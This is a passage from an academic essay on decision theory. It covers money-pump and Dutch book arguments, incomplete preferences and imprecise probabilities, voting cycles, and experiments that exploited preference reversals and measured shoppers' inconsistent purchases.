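Thornley concedes part of this. He thinks an agent following his policy acts as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap between them, something it prefers to one of the pair. Depending on which offers arrive, this might take a very long time or never happen. When the candidate gives up A, for example, she settles what she will do about B and A⁻, but nothing about A and B. She may take A back if the dean offers it, and then refuse B with an extra $20. An agent who was indifferent between A and B would have accepted that offer.

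Even this behaviour doesn't prove that she has a gap, since someone who wanted A all along might have taken the same roundabout route to it. Any single series of choices fits some complete set of preferences, so whether the agent has a gap depends on what else she might have chosen. Thornley also suggests that a preference may involve more than reliable choice. If the candidate preferred B to A⁻, she would take opportunities to shift probability from A⁻ to B, and a policy of never picking A⁻ doesn't commit her to that.

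Petersen calls the threatened loss of gaps *trammelling*, and argues with Eric Chen that it doesn't occur when the agent knows the whole tree. They compare the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have gone the other way, and walking towards the hay doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay.

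If the agent discovers new branches as it goes, this argument no longer applies directly. Petersen proves that its choices remain arbitrary if the new branches contain no new outcomes. New outcomes may close some gaps in practice, but only up to a limit. Suppose that preference and comparability are both transitive and that there are no chance events. The outcomes then fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes from the same class but no two from different classes. Its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

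The condition that comparability be transitive is demanding. It suits an agent who can't compare two options however much money is added to one of them. The dean's candidate can compare A with a version of B that pays $400 more, and that version with B, but she can't compare A with B. Once such contracts are among the possible outcomes, comparability isn't transitive for her, so the limit doesn't apply.

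Wentworth also objects that a policy like Petersen's "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent somehow picks a plan at the start, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that the agent was permitted to pick other plans. Both descriptions are accurate, and the agent avoids the loss on either one, so the difference doesn't affect whether an agent with gaps in its preferences has to lose money. It does matter to anyone who wants an AI system to keep those gaps after it starts acting.

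### Avoiding pumps without consistency

Petersen's agent still has fairly orderly preferences. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) reach a more sweeping result about whether money pumps justify the usual consistency conditions on behaviour. They define invulnerability to money pumps within a formal framework and add a requirement of *maximal opportunism*, so that an agent can't qualify as successful merely by turning down everything. They show that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency conditions.

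The candidate who plans to refuse all the dean's offers suggests how someone can be inconsistent and still safe. Her choices between pairs of contracts form a cycle, yet she leaves the Upfront Money Pump with A and all her money. Gustafsson objected that she acted against a preference at the last step. But this objection is about how her choices relate to her preferences, and someone who asks only what she does and what she loses won't find anything wrong.

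Cubitt and Sugden identify two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, do lead to orderly choice. An agent who meets all three chooses in line with a single ranking of the options and obeys the sure-thing principle, which says roughly that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on events in which both give the same result. Orderly choice therefore doesn't follow from avoiding losses and taking gains alone. A money-pump argument needs an additional premise about how an agent should choose, and in Gustafsson's version that premise is largely Decision-Tree Separability.

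## Bets: buying, selling and refusing

A bookmaker can exploit someone's degrees of belief much as the dean exploits the candidate's preferences. The *Dutch book argument*, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s, concludes that it is irrational to have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, because a bookmaker could then put together a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept but that together guarantee the agent a loss. People can normally refuse to bet, so this argument also has to explain why an agent who could have refused is irrational. It also assumes two-sided betting, meaning that the agent would buy or sell a bet at the same price.

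### One price for both sides

Suppose a bet on rain pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Rabinowicz calls a bet fair for an agent if she would take either side of it at the stated price. Her *betting rate* is the fair price divided by the payout, so if her fair price for the rain bet is $60, her rate is 0.6. In the argument, this rate counts as her degree of belief. The laws of probability require her rate for a certainty to be 1. They also require her rate for "one or the other" to be the sum of her rates for each if the two things can't both happen. Her rates for rain and for no rain must therefore add up to 1.

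De Finetti turned this into a game, which Alan Hájek describes in a handbook chapter, *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008). The agent moves first by announcing her rates. Her opponent then chooses the size of each bet and decides whether she buys or sells it. She has no further move. He needs to know her rates, but he doesn't need to know more than she does about the weather.

Exactly one of the two bets pays out, whatever the weather, so we can work out her result in advance:

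| Her rates for rain and no rain | She buys both $100 bets | She sells both $100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Pays $120, receives $100: loses $20 | Receives $120, pays $100: gains $20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Pays $80, receives $100: gains $20 | Receives $80, pays $100: loses $20 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Pays $100, receives $100: breaks even | Receives $100, pays $100: breaks even |

With rates of 0.6 and 0.6, she loses $20 just by buying both bets. If her rates are 0.4 and 0.4, buying both gains her $20, so she loses only if her opponent can also make her sell.

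Two-sided betting matters even more when neither of two outcomes has to happen. Suppose her rate is 0.3 for the Reds winning an election, 0.3 for the Blues, and 0.5 for one or the other. Her opponent sells her $100 bets on the first two for $60 in total and buys a $100 bet on the third from her for $50. If either party wins, she receives $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If another party wins, no bet pays. She loses $10 in every case. At those rates, the opponent could not have guaranteed her a loss by only selling to her or only buying from her.

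The table also shows that every sure loss has a matching sure gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and worries that it cancels out the argument. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, a possible sure gain looks like a reason to break them. His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with rates of 0.5 and 0.5 will then also buy both bets at $40 each and gain $20. So an agent who obeys the laws can still get the sure gain while avoiding the sure loss.

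### Making her bet

An agent with rates of 0.6 and 0.6 can keep her $20 by declining the second bet, or both. One response is to remove this option by putting her in a "forced betting situation", where she must announce her rates and accept whatever bets her opponent chooses, as in de Finetti's game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that breaking the laws of probability is irrational in such a situation, and that this conclusion also applies to other situations.

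This exchange is compelled, but unlike the dean's torn-up contract, it can impose a sure loss only on agents whose betting rates violate the laws of probability.

The encyclopedia describes several difficulties with the argument. The opponent might choose the sides that give her a sure gain. He might also fail to find the winning combination, since this can require knowing a complicated logical truth. And the rates she announces may not match her beliefs. Suppose she must state a rate for a mathematical claim that she knows is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which. A rate of 0.5 might reflect her evidence best, but an opponent who knows the answer can then take her money for certain. She may do better to announce 0 or 1 and hope she has guessed right.

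The rules of the game also require her to name a single price for both buying and selling each bet. Someone who would pay up to $40 for the bet on rain, but would want at least $60 to sell it, has no such price until she has to name one. The game can show which prices are foolish to announce, but not that she had a single price in mind before she was made to play.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

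De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a certain price must be happy to sell it at that price. The *Formal appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities traces the main doubt about this assumption to C. A. B. Smith, who in 1961 allowed a person's buying and selling prices to differ. Peter Walley built a general theory on this idea in 1991.

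The agent who buys the bet on rain for $40 or less will sell it only for $60 or more. Selling it for $60 loses her $40 if it rains and gains her $60 if it doesn't, and so does buying the bet on no rain for $40. Her highest buying prices are therefore $40 for each bet. Those prices gave her a sure loss of $20 in de Finetti's game, but they don't here, because nobody can make her sell at $40. She gains $20 if she buys both bets at $40, sells both at $60, or buys the bet on rain for $40 and sells it again for $60.

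She can still lose on a single bet, but no set of bets she accepts guarantees a loss. Suppose the chance of rain is one half, so that each $100 bet is worth $50 on average. She never pays more than $40 or sells for less than $60, so every bet she accepts has an average gain of at least $10. Any combination of these bets also has a positive average gain, so it can't lose in every case. The proof works as long as some probability makes all her prices favorable, whether or not she believes that probability is correct.

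Avoiding a sure loss is therefore much easier than having one exact probability. With these two bets, she avoids it as long as her highest buying prices add up to no more than $100. Hájek notes that an agent who never pays anything for a bet, and never sells one for less than its full payout, is safe from every Dutch book.

Walley's theory asks for more than safety. It places four conditions on the set of bets that an agent would accept:

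- It includes every bet that wins whatever happens.
- It includes no bet that loses whatever happens.
- If it includes a bet, it includes the same bet at any other size.
- If it includes two bets, it includes the two together.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent who meets these conditions bets as if she had a set of probabilities and paid no more for a bet than the lowest value any of them gives it. The agent with prices of $40 and $60 has the set of all probabilities of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. To reduce the set to a single probability, we also need her to accept, for every bet, either that bet or its opposite.

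This further condition is a form of completeness. At $50, the agent has a preferential gap between buying the bet on rain and declining it, and she still has no preference if the price falls to $49. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses bets of this kind as an example of options where a small improvement to one needn't settle the choice. Two-sided betting rules out such gaps by assumption. So the Dutch book argument may show that exact degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but it can't show that degrees of belief should be exact.

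### Refusing two bets that win together

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tries to show this in another way. He begins with a case that seems to count against exact probabilities. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems odd to insist on 54%, or any other exact figure, as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers think the right response is a range, such as 10% to 80%.

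Elga's objection involves two bets, here on rain:

| What she accepts | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B only | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both | Wins $5 | Wins $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows she will get Bet A and then, immediately, Bet B. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't change her mind about the weather between the bets.

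If she thinks the chance of rain is exactly *p*, her expected gain is 15 − 25*p* dollars from Bet A and 25*p* − 10 dollars from Bet B. She wants Bet A if *p* is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one of them. But if her probability for rain is a range from 10% to 80%, her expected result ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5 on Bet A, and from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10 on Bet B. Neither bet is clearly good or bad. If she may therefore refuse each one, she may refuse both and end with nothing, when accepting both would have given her $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this.

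In this case, the agent loses nothing she already has, but she misses out on a sure gain because she can decline. Gustafsson denies that forgoing a sure benefit is enough to show irrationality, since even an orderly agent may have to forgo one in an infinite series of offers. But that reason doesn't apply to Elga's case, where anyone with an exact probability accepts at least one of the two bets. Such people don't always end up richer than Elga's agent, since someone confident of dry weather takes only Bet A and loses $10 if it rains.

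Some defenders of ranges accept that one may refuse both bets. Levi thought one need not use the same probability in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George C. Marshall called a person a coward for refusing to take either side of a bet, and replied that he was sure "cowards may be rational". Elga finds it implausible that one may refuse both, but admits he has no further argument and asks readers to imagine the case vividly and agree with him.

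He also considers four rules that would stop the agent from refusing both bets while letting her keep a range:

| Rule | How it works | Elga's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | She bets as if the chance of rain were 45%, the middle of her range | A ticket paying $100 if it rains is then worth exactly $45 to her, which is as precise as the probability she wanted to avoid |
| Narrowing | Refusing Bet A narrows her range to 60–80%, so she wants Bet B | Putting on a rain-poncho would make her confident of rain, with no new evidence |
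| Planning | When she refuses Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B, and she keeps to the plan | She cares only about money, and breaking the plan costs her none |
| Sequence | Each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is not | When Bet B arrives, it has the same consequences for her whether or not she refused Bet A |

The objections to planning and sequence rely on the idea behind Decision-Tree Separability, which is that only the options an agent can still reach matter. Someone who rejects this principle can follow a policy like Petersen's. At the start, accepting both bets is better than accepting neither on every probability in her range, so she rules out ending with neither. If she then refuses Bet A, she accepts Bet B. As with the candidate's contracts, whether her gaps are a defect depends on whether she may consider an option she has already given up.

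### Looking ahead to the second bet

Another reply doesn't require her to look back. On the rule of *maximising minimum expected utility*, an agent works out the lowest expected gain that any probability in her range gives to each option, and chooses the option for which this figure is highest. Considered alone, Bet A has a minimum of −$5 and Bet B a minimum of −$7.50, so she would refuse either. Elga had concluded that she would refuse both in sequence too. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule against him, and Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers:

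| Before Bet B | Minimum if she accepts Bet B | Minimum if she refuses Bet B | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has accepted Bet A | $5 | −$5 | Accepts |
| She has refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuses |

If she looks ahead, she knows that she will accept both bets if she accepts Bet A, and refuse both if she refuses it. She is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so she accepts. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument does not refute this rule, but objected that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

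Mahtani objects to every reply of this kind, whatever rule it uses. She argues that people with imprecise beliefs typically don't bet predictably. Such a person may accept or refuse on a whim when asked to pay 45 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains in London on a distant date. She compares this to guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets after a brief look. If the agent can't predict what she will do about Bet B, she can't use that prediction to decide about Bet A. Mahtani thinks planning and sequence are more likely to explain why someone who usually wavers would still take at least one of these two bets.

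Her objection applies to people who decide by whim, but an agent with a range of probabilities can be perfectly predictable if she fixes her buying and selling prices and declines to trade at any price in between. Fixed prices alone won't get her the $5. If she keeps what she holds unless a change is better by every probability in her range, she refuses Bet A and then Bet B. Even if someone gave her Bet A, she would refuse to add Bet B, because Bet A alone is better by those probabilities in her range on which rain is unlikely. The maximin agent would add Bet B, because she compares the worst expected result of each whole position, and the two bets together guarantee $5.

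### Each bet but not the package

Looking ahead helps the maximin agent only because the bets arrive one after the other. Rabinowicz points out that if they arrived together and she considered each on its own, she would refuse both. Sahlin and Weirich reply that an agent who gets both offers at once can also accept the pair, and their rule forbids her to refuse both. She has to consider the two bets together to see that she can accept the pair.

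The Dutch book argument raises the same issue in reverse. An agent with betting rates of 0.6 and 0.6 accepts each bet at $60, but concluding that she should pay $120 for both requires another premise. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* lists this premise separately as the *Package Principle*: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both.

Frederic Schick rejected this premise in 1986. It fails in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might gladly spend $2 on either of two bets that could win him the price of a magazine, but he won't make both and risk having to walk home. Hájek adds a case in which one bet affects the chances of winning another. He is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics,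 so if he bets on Labour, he should be less confident about her mood.

A defender of the principle can answer the bus fare example by measuring payouts in utility instead of money, and can try to exclude bets that affect each other. But Hájek notes that the argument would then not cover someone who breaks the laws of probability only in her beliefs about the subjects of those excluded bets, though it was supposed to apply to her too.

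Even without complications such as bus fares or angry spouses, the agent can see that the two bets on the weather together pay exactly $100. She can buy one for $60 and refuse the other. Rabinowicz thinks this isn't a logical mistake, because the value of a whole often differs from the summed value of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

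A knife and a fork are worth more together because people use them together, but the payouts of the two bets can't help or hinder each other in this way, because she never receives both. If she values every dollar equally, the pair can be worth less than $120 to her only because of how she weighs uncertain payouts, and her critics think she weighs them wrongly. Schick's point therefore shows how she can avoid the loss, but not that her rates are reasonable.

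Refusing a package of bets also protects an agent in cases where separate buying and selling prices don't. An agent with separate prices can still accept the Package Principle, and Walley's fourth condition requires her to treat two acceptable bets as acceptable together. Separate prices protect her if she would pay $40 for each bet, but if she would pay $60 for each, she loses money just by buying both and has to refuse the package to avoid the loss.

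### Deciding one bet at a time

Rabinowicz holds that all these schemes, like money pumps, work only on "disunified" agents. An agent who knows her logic and mathematics, prefers more money to less, and makes one decision about all the bets will see that refusing all of them is better than accepting all of them. She might still take one or two, but that wouldn't give her a sure loss. (A single bet can guarantee a loss if she misprices a logical truth, but then she has failed to recognise that it is a logical truth.)

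Foresight alone does not protect an agent when the bets come at different times. Rabinowicz takes an example from David Christensen, in which the agent violates Reflection because she distrusts an opinion she may come to hold. Today she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by tomorrow her confidence in rain on Sunday will have dropped to one half or less. She thinks this drop would be a mistake, because even supposing it happens, she now puts the chance of rain at three quarters. A bookmaker offers her two bets today and may buy one from her tomorrow.

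| Transaction | If she loses confidence | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Today she pays $1 for a bet that pays $5 if she loses confidence | Gains $4 | Loses $1 |
| Today she pays $15 for a bet that pays $20 if it rains, with a refund if she doesn't lose confidence | Pays $15 | Gets a refund |
| Tomorrow, if she has lost confidence, she sells a bet that pays $20 if it rains | Receives $10 | No offer |
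| Total | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |

If it rains after she has lost confidence, she receives $20 on one bet and pays $20 on the other, so the weather doesn't change her total.

Brian Skyrms pointed out that if she foresees this and refuses today's bets, the bookmaker can still make tomorrow's offer. Suppose he will. By her present judgment, there is a one in five chance that she will then sell a bet worth $15 for $10, so she expects to lose $1 on average even if she refuses everything today. Today's bets are fair by her own rates, so they don't change this average. If the bookmaker adds ten cents to every bet she accepts, she does better on average by accepting them, and ends up losing 70 or 80 cents for certain. Like the candidate facing repeated offers, she could avoid the loss by refusing everything, but she can't refuse tomorrow's offer today.

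### Levi's opposite view

Isaac Levi concluded from cases like this that arguments based on offers made at different times don't work. In a 2002 paper that Rabinowicz discusses, Levi argued that an agent is irrational if she chooses one option when another available option would be better whatever happens. When all the bets arrive together, refusing them all is such an option. When they arrive over time, the agent can only predict her later choices, so she cannot choose at the start to refuse them all. Her loss is like a tax on her beliefs and preferences, which she could avoid by changing them. Levi compared such a change to sour grapes and denied that rationality requires it.

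Rabinowicz replies that we can give the agent the missing option of refusing everything. Suppose she could settle the whole series at the start, and would stick to her decision, but in fact decides on each offer as it comes. She can then refuse everything, just as someone who considers simultaneous bets one by one can. Levi answered in 2006 that an agent who ignores some of her options is irrational for that reason alone. If so, we can no longer infer anything about her beliefs from her loss, because her way of deciding is already at fault, whether the offers come together or over time.

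| View | Bets offered together | Bets offered over time |
|---|---|---|
| Levi in 2002 | The argument works, because she could choose to refuse them all | The argument fails, because she can't now choose her later refusals |
| Levi in 2006 | The fault lies in considering the bets separately | The same, if she could have settled the whole series |
| Rabinowicz | A weak reason to obey the laws, because considering the bets together is easy | A stronger reason, because settling everything in advance is hard |

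Rabinowicz thinks the later view demands too much, since almost every decision leaves out some more detailed or more complicated option. He suggests a milder requirement, that an agent who considers an option should also consider at least one alternative that is better whatever happens, if one is available. Someone who decides about bets one by one can meet it. Refusing all the bets is better than accepting all of them, but she is only considering whether to accept the current one. In some outcomes, accepting that bet is at least as good as refusing every bet.

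This is a good defence of people who decide on offers one at a time, as they arrive. It is less convincing when two bets are offered at once, and Rabinowicz agrees. To lose on simultaneous bets, the agent has to decide on each one while disregarding what she is doing about the others. He finds it ironic that the classic Dutch book, the most influential of these arguments, is weaker than the later ones. If someone can consider a few bets together and decline some of them, the threat of loss gives her little reason to change her degrees of belief.

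### Whether the loss matters at all

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument would not mind this result. Lewis, whom Levy quotes on refusing the sneaky bookmaker, thought that the book only reveals the agent's contradictory opinions. Ramsey had similarly written, in a passage that Hájek reproduces, that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

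On this reading, it no longer matters whether the agent can decline. An agent with rates of 0.6 and 0.6 values the two bets at $120 when she considers them separately and at $100 when she notices that one of them must pay. These valuations conflict even if she never bets.

However, the two figures conflict only if she should value the pair at the sum of its parts. Someone who rejects the Package Principle denies that she has given one thing two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person can break the laws of probability without giving the same thing two values. For example, she might be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that anyone has proved it. When the bets come at different times, Christensen thinks it is no more irrational for her to value a bet differently on two days than for a husband and wife to value it differently on the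 same day.

The inconsistency reading also still needs two-sided prices, though only for some violations. The table compares what the agent's rates imply about the pair of $100 bets, which is certain to pay exactly $100:

| Her rates | If each rate gives her one price for buying and selling | If each rate gives only the most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | The pair is worth $120: a conflict | The pair is worth at least $120: a conflict |
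| 0.4 and 0.4 | The pair is worth $80: a conflict | The pair is worth at least $80: no conflict |

If she would pay up to $40 for each bet, she is committed only to the pair being worth $80 or more, which it is. Her prices are inconsistent only if each bet is also worth no more than $40 to her, meaning that she would sell it at that price too. The same is true of the election. If 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are only buying rates, she values the combined bet at $60 or more when she considers the parties separately and at $50 or more when she considers them together, and both can be true. She would fail Walley's fourth condition because she isn't ready to pay $60 for the combined bet, but she would not have contradicted herself or exposed herself to a sure loss.

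Christensen tried to free the argument from actual betting by saying that an agent's degrees of belief only "sanction" certain bets as fair, and she need not want to make them. But his 1996 paper still explains a degree of belief as the rate at which the agent would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet. An agent who would buy a bet for at most $40 and sell it for at least $60 isn't indifferent between the sides at any price. At $50 she prefers neither side, but she isn't indifferent, because she still prefers neither if the price moves by a dollar.

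## Optional and compelled exchanges among people

Whether people can decline an exchange depends on what they would have if they refused. A customer who refuses a sale keeps her money. A tenant whose lease is ending can refuse the landlord's new terms, but she can't keep the flat. A committee member can vote against a motion, but the others may still pass it.

### Sales, leases and job offers

People rarely meet a money pump in ordinary shopping. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, think that transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks. They suspect that simple habits, such as ignoring offers that arrive at the door or by email, protect people more than consistent preferences do. These habits work just as well for someone with cyclic preferences.

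Participants in an online discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, found few cases that fit. People pay to replace their wardrobes and later buy the old styles again, but they want to wear whatever is in fashion. Gamblers lose money repeatedly, but they may be paying for the excitement. The closest case came from a player of the online game EverQuest, who traded away a weapon and some money in the hope of getting a better weapon. After a chain of deals, he traded back for his original weapon and had much less money. He could have refused every deal. However, he sometimes realised after a deal that it had left him worse off, so he may have misjudged the weapons rather than had cyclic preferences among them.

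Another participant described an exchange that people can't refuse. Australian workers had to put 9% of their salary into a retirement account, which amounts to lending it to a financial institution. Most of them also borrowed from the same few institutions at a higher rate of interest. Someone replied that a mandatory payment doesn't make a classic money pump. This is right because workers have to make the payment even if their preferences are orderly.

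People can decline leases and job offers for a while. Suppose a lease ends on 30 June and the landlord will renew it for an extra $20 a month. A tenant who agrees isn't paying for something she could have kept, because refusing would leave her without a flat in July. But the landlord could still run a money pump in March by swapping her flat for a second one, then a third, and then charging her a fee to return to her own. She would then have paid for something she could have kept until the end of June.

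A job offer also has a deadline. If the candidate's contract A in Gustafsson's example lapses on Friday, the dean has to finish his trades by then. From Saturday, the candidate is in the same position as if the dean had torn up the contract.

### Votes that one member can't refuse

Suppose a committee of three has to choose one of three plans. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, so the majorities form the same cycle as among the committed democrat's voters. The chair holds a vote between two of the plans, then a vote between the winner and the remaining plan.

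| First vote | Second vote | Result if members follow their rankings | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

In the first row, A beats B and then loses to C. Members who look ahead know that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C. For them, the first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and two of the three prefer B. A chair who knows the rankings and whether the members look ahead can get any of the three plans adopted by choosing the order.

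Suppose plan A is already in force. It is on the agenda in every row, so the committee can keep it, but whether it does depends on the order of the votes. Many legislatures vote on amendments first and on the amended bill last, which puts the status quo in the second vote, as in the second row. The committee then keeps A if the members just follow their rankings, and replaces it with C if they look ahead. If A has expired, or the chair offers only B and C, the committee has to give A up. B then wins, although two of the three members prefer A to B.

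A committee can also pay to end up with the plan it already had. Suppose a committee of three starts with plan A, and an outsider charges its shared fund $20 for each change of plan. The members vote to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, by two to one each time. They have plan A again and $60 less. The committee could have declined every change, but each member was outvoted on one of them and was compelled to accept it.

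None of the three has cyclic preferences. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, the loss is not evidence that any of them is irrational. At most, it is an objection to deciding such questions by a series of majority votes.

### Experiments that pumped people

Experimenters have tried to pump individuals by using *preference reversals*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. In a typical experiment, a subject chooses between a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a small chance of a large prize. She also states the lowest price she would accept for each bet. Many subjects choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

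A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted from an interview shows what an exploiter could do with such answers. The subject, a college student, had dealt with these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | His latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 386 points | 400 points |
| Long shot | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 385 points | 550 points |

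The participant had chosen the safe bet all three times. When Lichtenstein suggested that his answers were contradictory, he said that he had "no qualms". She then proposed a game. He agreed to buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell her the safe bet for 401 points. He ended with neither bet, as he had begun, and with 149 fewer points.

The student could have declined every trade. Before the last one, he remarked that he was losing money, but by then refusing would not have helped, because it would have left him with a bet he valued at 400 points and had paid 550 for. He needed to refuse the first trade, as a candidate who looks ahead might.

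In the experiments with real money, subjects had less freedom. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, had subjects choose between the bets in six pairs, price all twelve bets, and then repeat both tasks in a second run. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes the design. The experimenters didn't tell subjects about the money pump. They said only that they might make any transaction consistent with the subjects' own decisions. After each run, they took one group through one round of trades for every pair on which a subject had reversed. A subject who had priced the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, but had chosen the safe bet, lost $2.

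| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average price gap, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Each reversal cost the subject the gap between her two prices. Multiplying the average number of reversals by the average gap gives a loss of roughly $8 per subject in the pumped group in the first run and $3 in the second. The gaps shrank in both groups, but the number of reversals fell much more among the subjects who had lost money.

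Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, kept only the money pump. Their 83 subjects said which bet in a pair they preferred and gave a "fair" price for each, knowing that they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. If a subject's answers were inconsistent, she went through a losing round of trades and answered again about the same pair. She moved on to the next pair only when her answers were consistent.

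Braga reports that 29 subjects reversed on the first pair and took 1.7 rounds on average to stop. Sixteen subjects reversed on the second pair and seven on the third. Of the 83 subjects, 46 lost money at least once, but only six reversed on more than one pair.

In both experiments, subjects could not refuse a trade once they had given their answers. Loomes and colleagues write that Chu and Chu's subjects "are compelled" to make the losing trades. But the trades depended on the subjects' answers, so anyone could avoid the losing ones by answering consistently. The experiments resemble de Finetti's betting game, where the agent can't refuse a bet but sets the prices herself. A tenant at the end of a lease is in a different position, because no set of preferences would let her stay at the old rent.

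This makes the experiments a poor test of whether people would go along with a money pump. A subject who priced a bet at $5 might have changed her mind if someone had asked her for $5 and let her refuse. At least in the first run, Berg and colleagues' subjects also didn't know what the experimenters would do with their answers, so they lacked the knowledge that Gustafsson's principle requires.

It is also doubtful that many of the subjects had cyclic preferences. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money, which in many cases lay between their prices for the two bets. If someone chose the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, her choices formed a cycle. Braga reports that only 10% of the 620 relevant reversals fitted this pattern. In about two-thirds of them,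 the person had overpriced the long shot, and chose a sum smaller than her price over the bet itself. So most reversals seem to occur because people evaluate bets differently when they price them than when they choose between them.

The lesson subjects learned carried over to other questions. According to Loomes and colleagues, *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) found this even when the new questions were hypothetical and concerned such things as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. In a later study by Cherry and Shogren, explaining money pumps with made-up examples was enough, without taking anyone's money. But when Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent answers, preference reversals didn't fade.

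This is evidence about what people lose by giving inconsistent answers and how they respond to the loss. It doesn't bear on Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that a pump be possible. The interview is a little more relevant to rationality, because the student changed his opinion of his own answers. The loss persuaded him that the pattern "ain't so good", as he admitted after the game, but it didn't show him which answer to change. He still thought that he would be happier playing the safe bet and that a price below 400 points for the long shot would be wrong.

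### What shoppers could have saved

Economists also use money pumps to measure how far people's purchases depart from consistent choice. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple example with two goods, which we can call bread and milk:

| Period | Price of bread | Price of milk | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other period's purchase |
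|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 bread, 2 milk | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 bread, 1 milk | $5 | $4 |

In each period, the consumer could have bought the other period's basket and had $1 left over. Her first purchase suggests that she prefers the basket with more milk, and her second suggests that she prefers the one with more bread. A trader who knew this in advance could sell her the basket she wants for $5 in each period and restock with the other for $4. He would end with the same stock and $2 more.

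Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index. If someone buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, and each purchase was made when the other basket was affordable, the index is

[p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)] / (p · x + p′ · x′),

where p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The top line is the trader's profit and the bottom line is the consumer's total spending. In the example, the index is $2 out of $10, or 20%. The same calculation works for longer cycles.

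Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 made inconsistent purchases. The index was typically about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household with average spending on food. It tended to be higher for older, poorer and less educated households. But the researchers used shelf prices, and some households paid less because they had coupons. Price errors of that size could account for the inconsistencies, so the data don't rule out that every household chose consistently.

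Nobody ran this pump on the households, and Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character". Declining his trades would not have helped a household, because he charges shop prices for exactly the food it wants, and it would pay the same amount at the shop. His profit is what the household could have saved by buying the same baskets in a different order.

Later measures differ in how they summarize the possible profits. Echenique and colleagues average over a household's cycles. According to Lanier and colleagues, *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations* (2013) uses the largest profit from a single cycle. Lanier and colleagues calculate the most a trader could make from the whole record by rearranging the purchases in any way. They prove that this amount equals the least the consumer can have overspent if she was trying to get a given total utility over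 all the periods as cheaply as possible.

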